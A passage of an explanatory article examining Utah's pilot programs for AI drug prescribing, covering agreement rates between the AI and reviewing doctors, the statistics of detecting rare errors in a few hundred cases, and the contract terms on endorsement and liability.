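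Such a scheme makes a track record useful to a newcomer because the tested cases closely resemble the patient's own and someone outside the company watches for changes. Both conditions can weaken over time. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first.

A pilot can also correct a company's own figures. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's data at launch showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases. The pilot's figure was 91% on first review, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations so far, so the company believes it already meets the state's 95% standard.

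However, doctors can agree with the AI when it is wrong. Reviewing doctors see the AI's choice before they make their own, which may draw them towards it, as it did Recchia and colleagues' participants. If they would approve nearly any plausible prescription, their approval is weak evidence that the prescription is right. The state could measure this by mixing some deliberately wrong prescriptions in with the real ones and counting how many the doctors catch.

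### What 500 cases can show about a rare error

The pilot is large enough to reveal common faults, but rare ones are much harder to find. If the AI chose an unsuitable cream for one patient in 20, the doctors would expect to see about five such cases in the first 100.

If an error, such as prescribing to a patient the rules exclude, has a true rate of *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if the chance of seeing no errors at that rate is below 5%. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a rate of roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so after 500 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

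| Cases without an error | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of so clean a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

The third row matches Doctronic's plan, in which doctors review the first 250 patients at the time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The rows all hold only if the reviewers would notice the error and future patients resemble the earlier ones.

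Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the stakes. By the decision rule, the highest tolerable error rate is *G* ÷ (*L* + *G*). If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a success is good, the limit is about 2%, and about 150 cases without an error would be enough to show that the rate is below it. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%, and it would take about 3,000 such cases. An acne cream probably falls in the first group, so it is a good place to start, but 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

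The monthly sample adds evidence slowly. If the AI made ten serious mistakes in a month and doctors looked at a random tenth of the prescriptions, they would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the mistakes. Doctors also review every case with a noticeable side effect, so they should find the mistakes that cause one, but they may miss a treatment that simply fails to work.

### What officials and contracts say about relying on AI

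Professional bodies have mostly addressed regulators, not patients. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said that AI without input from a physician poses serious risks to patients and physicians. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Utah board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the board's own letter in April. None of these bodies has given patients a figure for how reliable a system should be before they follow its advice.

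Utah tells the public that a pilot is not an endorsement. Its contract with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also forbids the company from implying an endorsement in its advertising.

The contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of use to disclaim or restrict its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and requires it to show those terms to the state before the launch. According to the office, companies in the prescribing pilots must also carry insurance for such harm or cover it themselves, and every prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence. These requirements partly answer Sparrow and Flenady's objection that nobody accepts responsibility for what a machine tells people.

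Mello finds the earlier Doctronic contract unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration, since a state can waive only its own rules. The right to sue does little to lower *L* for patients, because they get compensation only after an injury and only if they can prove what caused it.

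These terms apply only to one company's product and one set of tasks. A person in Utah who describes the same acne to a general chatbot gets no doctor's review under the agreement, and the record Nolla builds is not evidence about the chatbot's advice.
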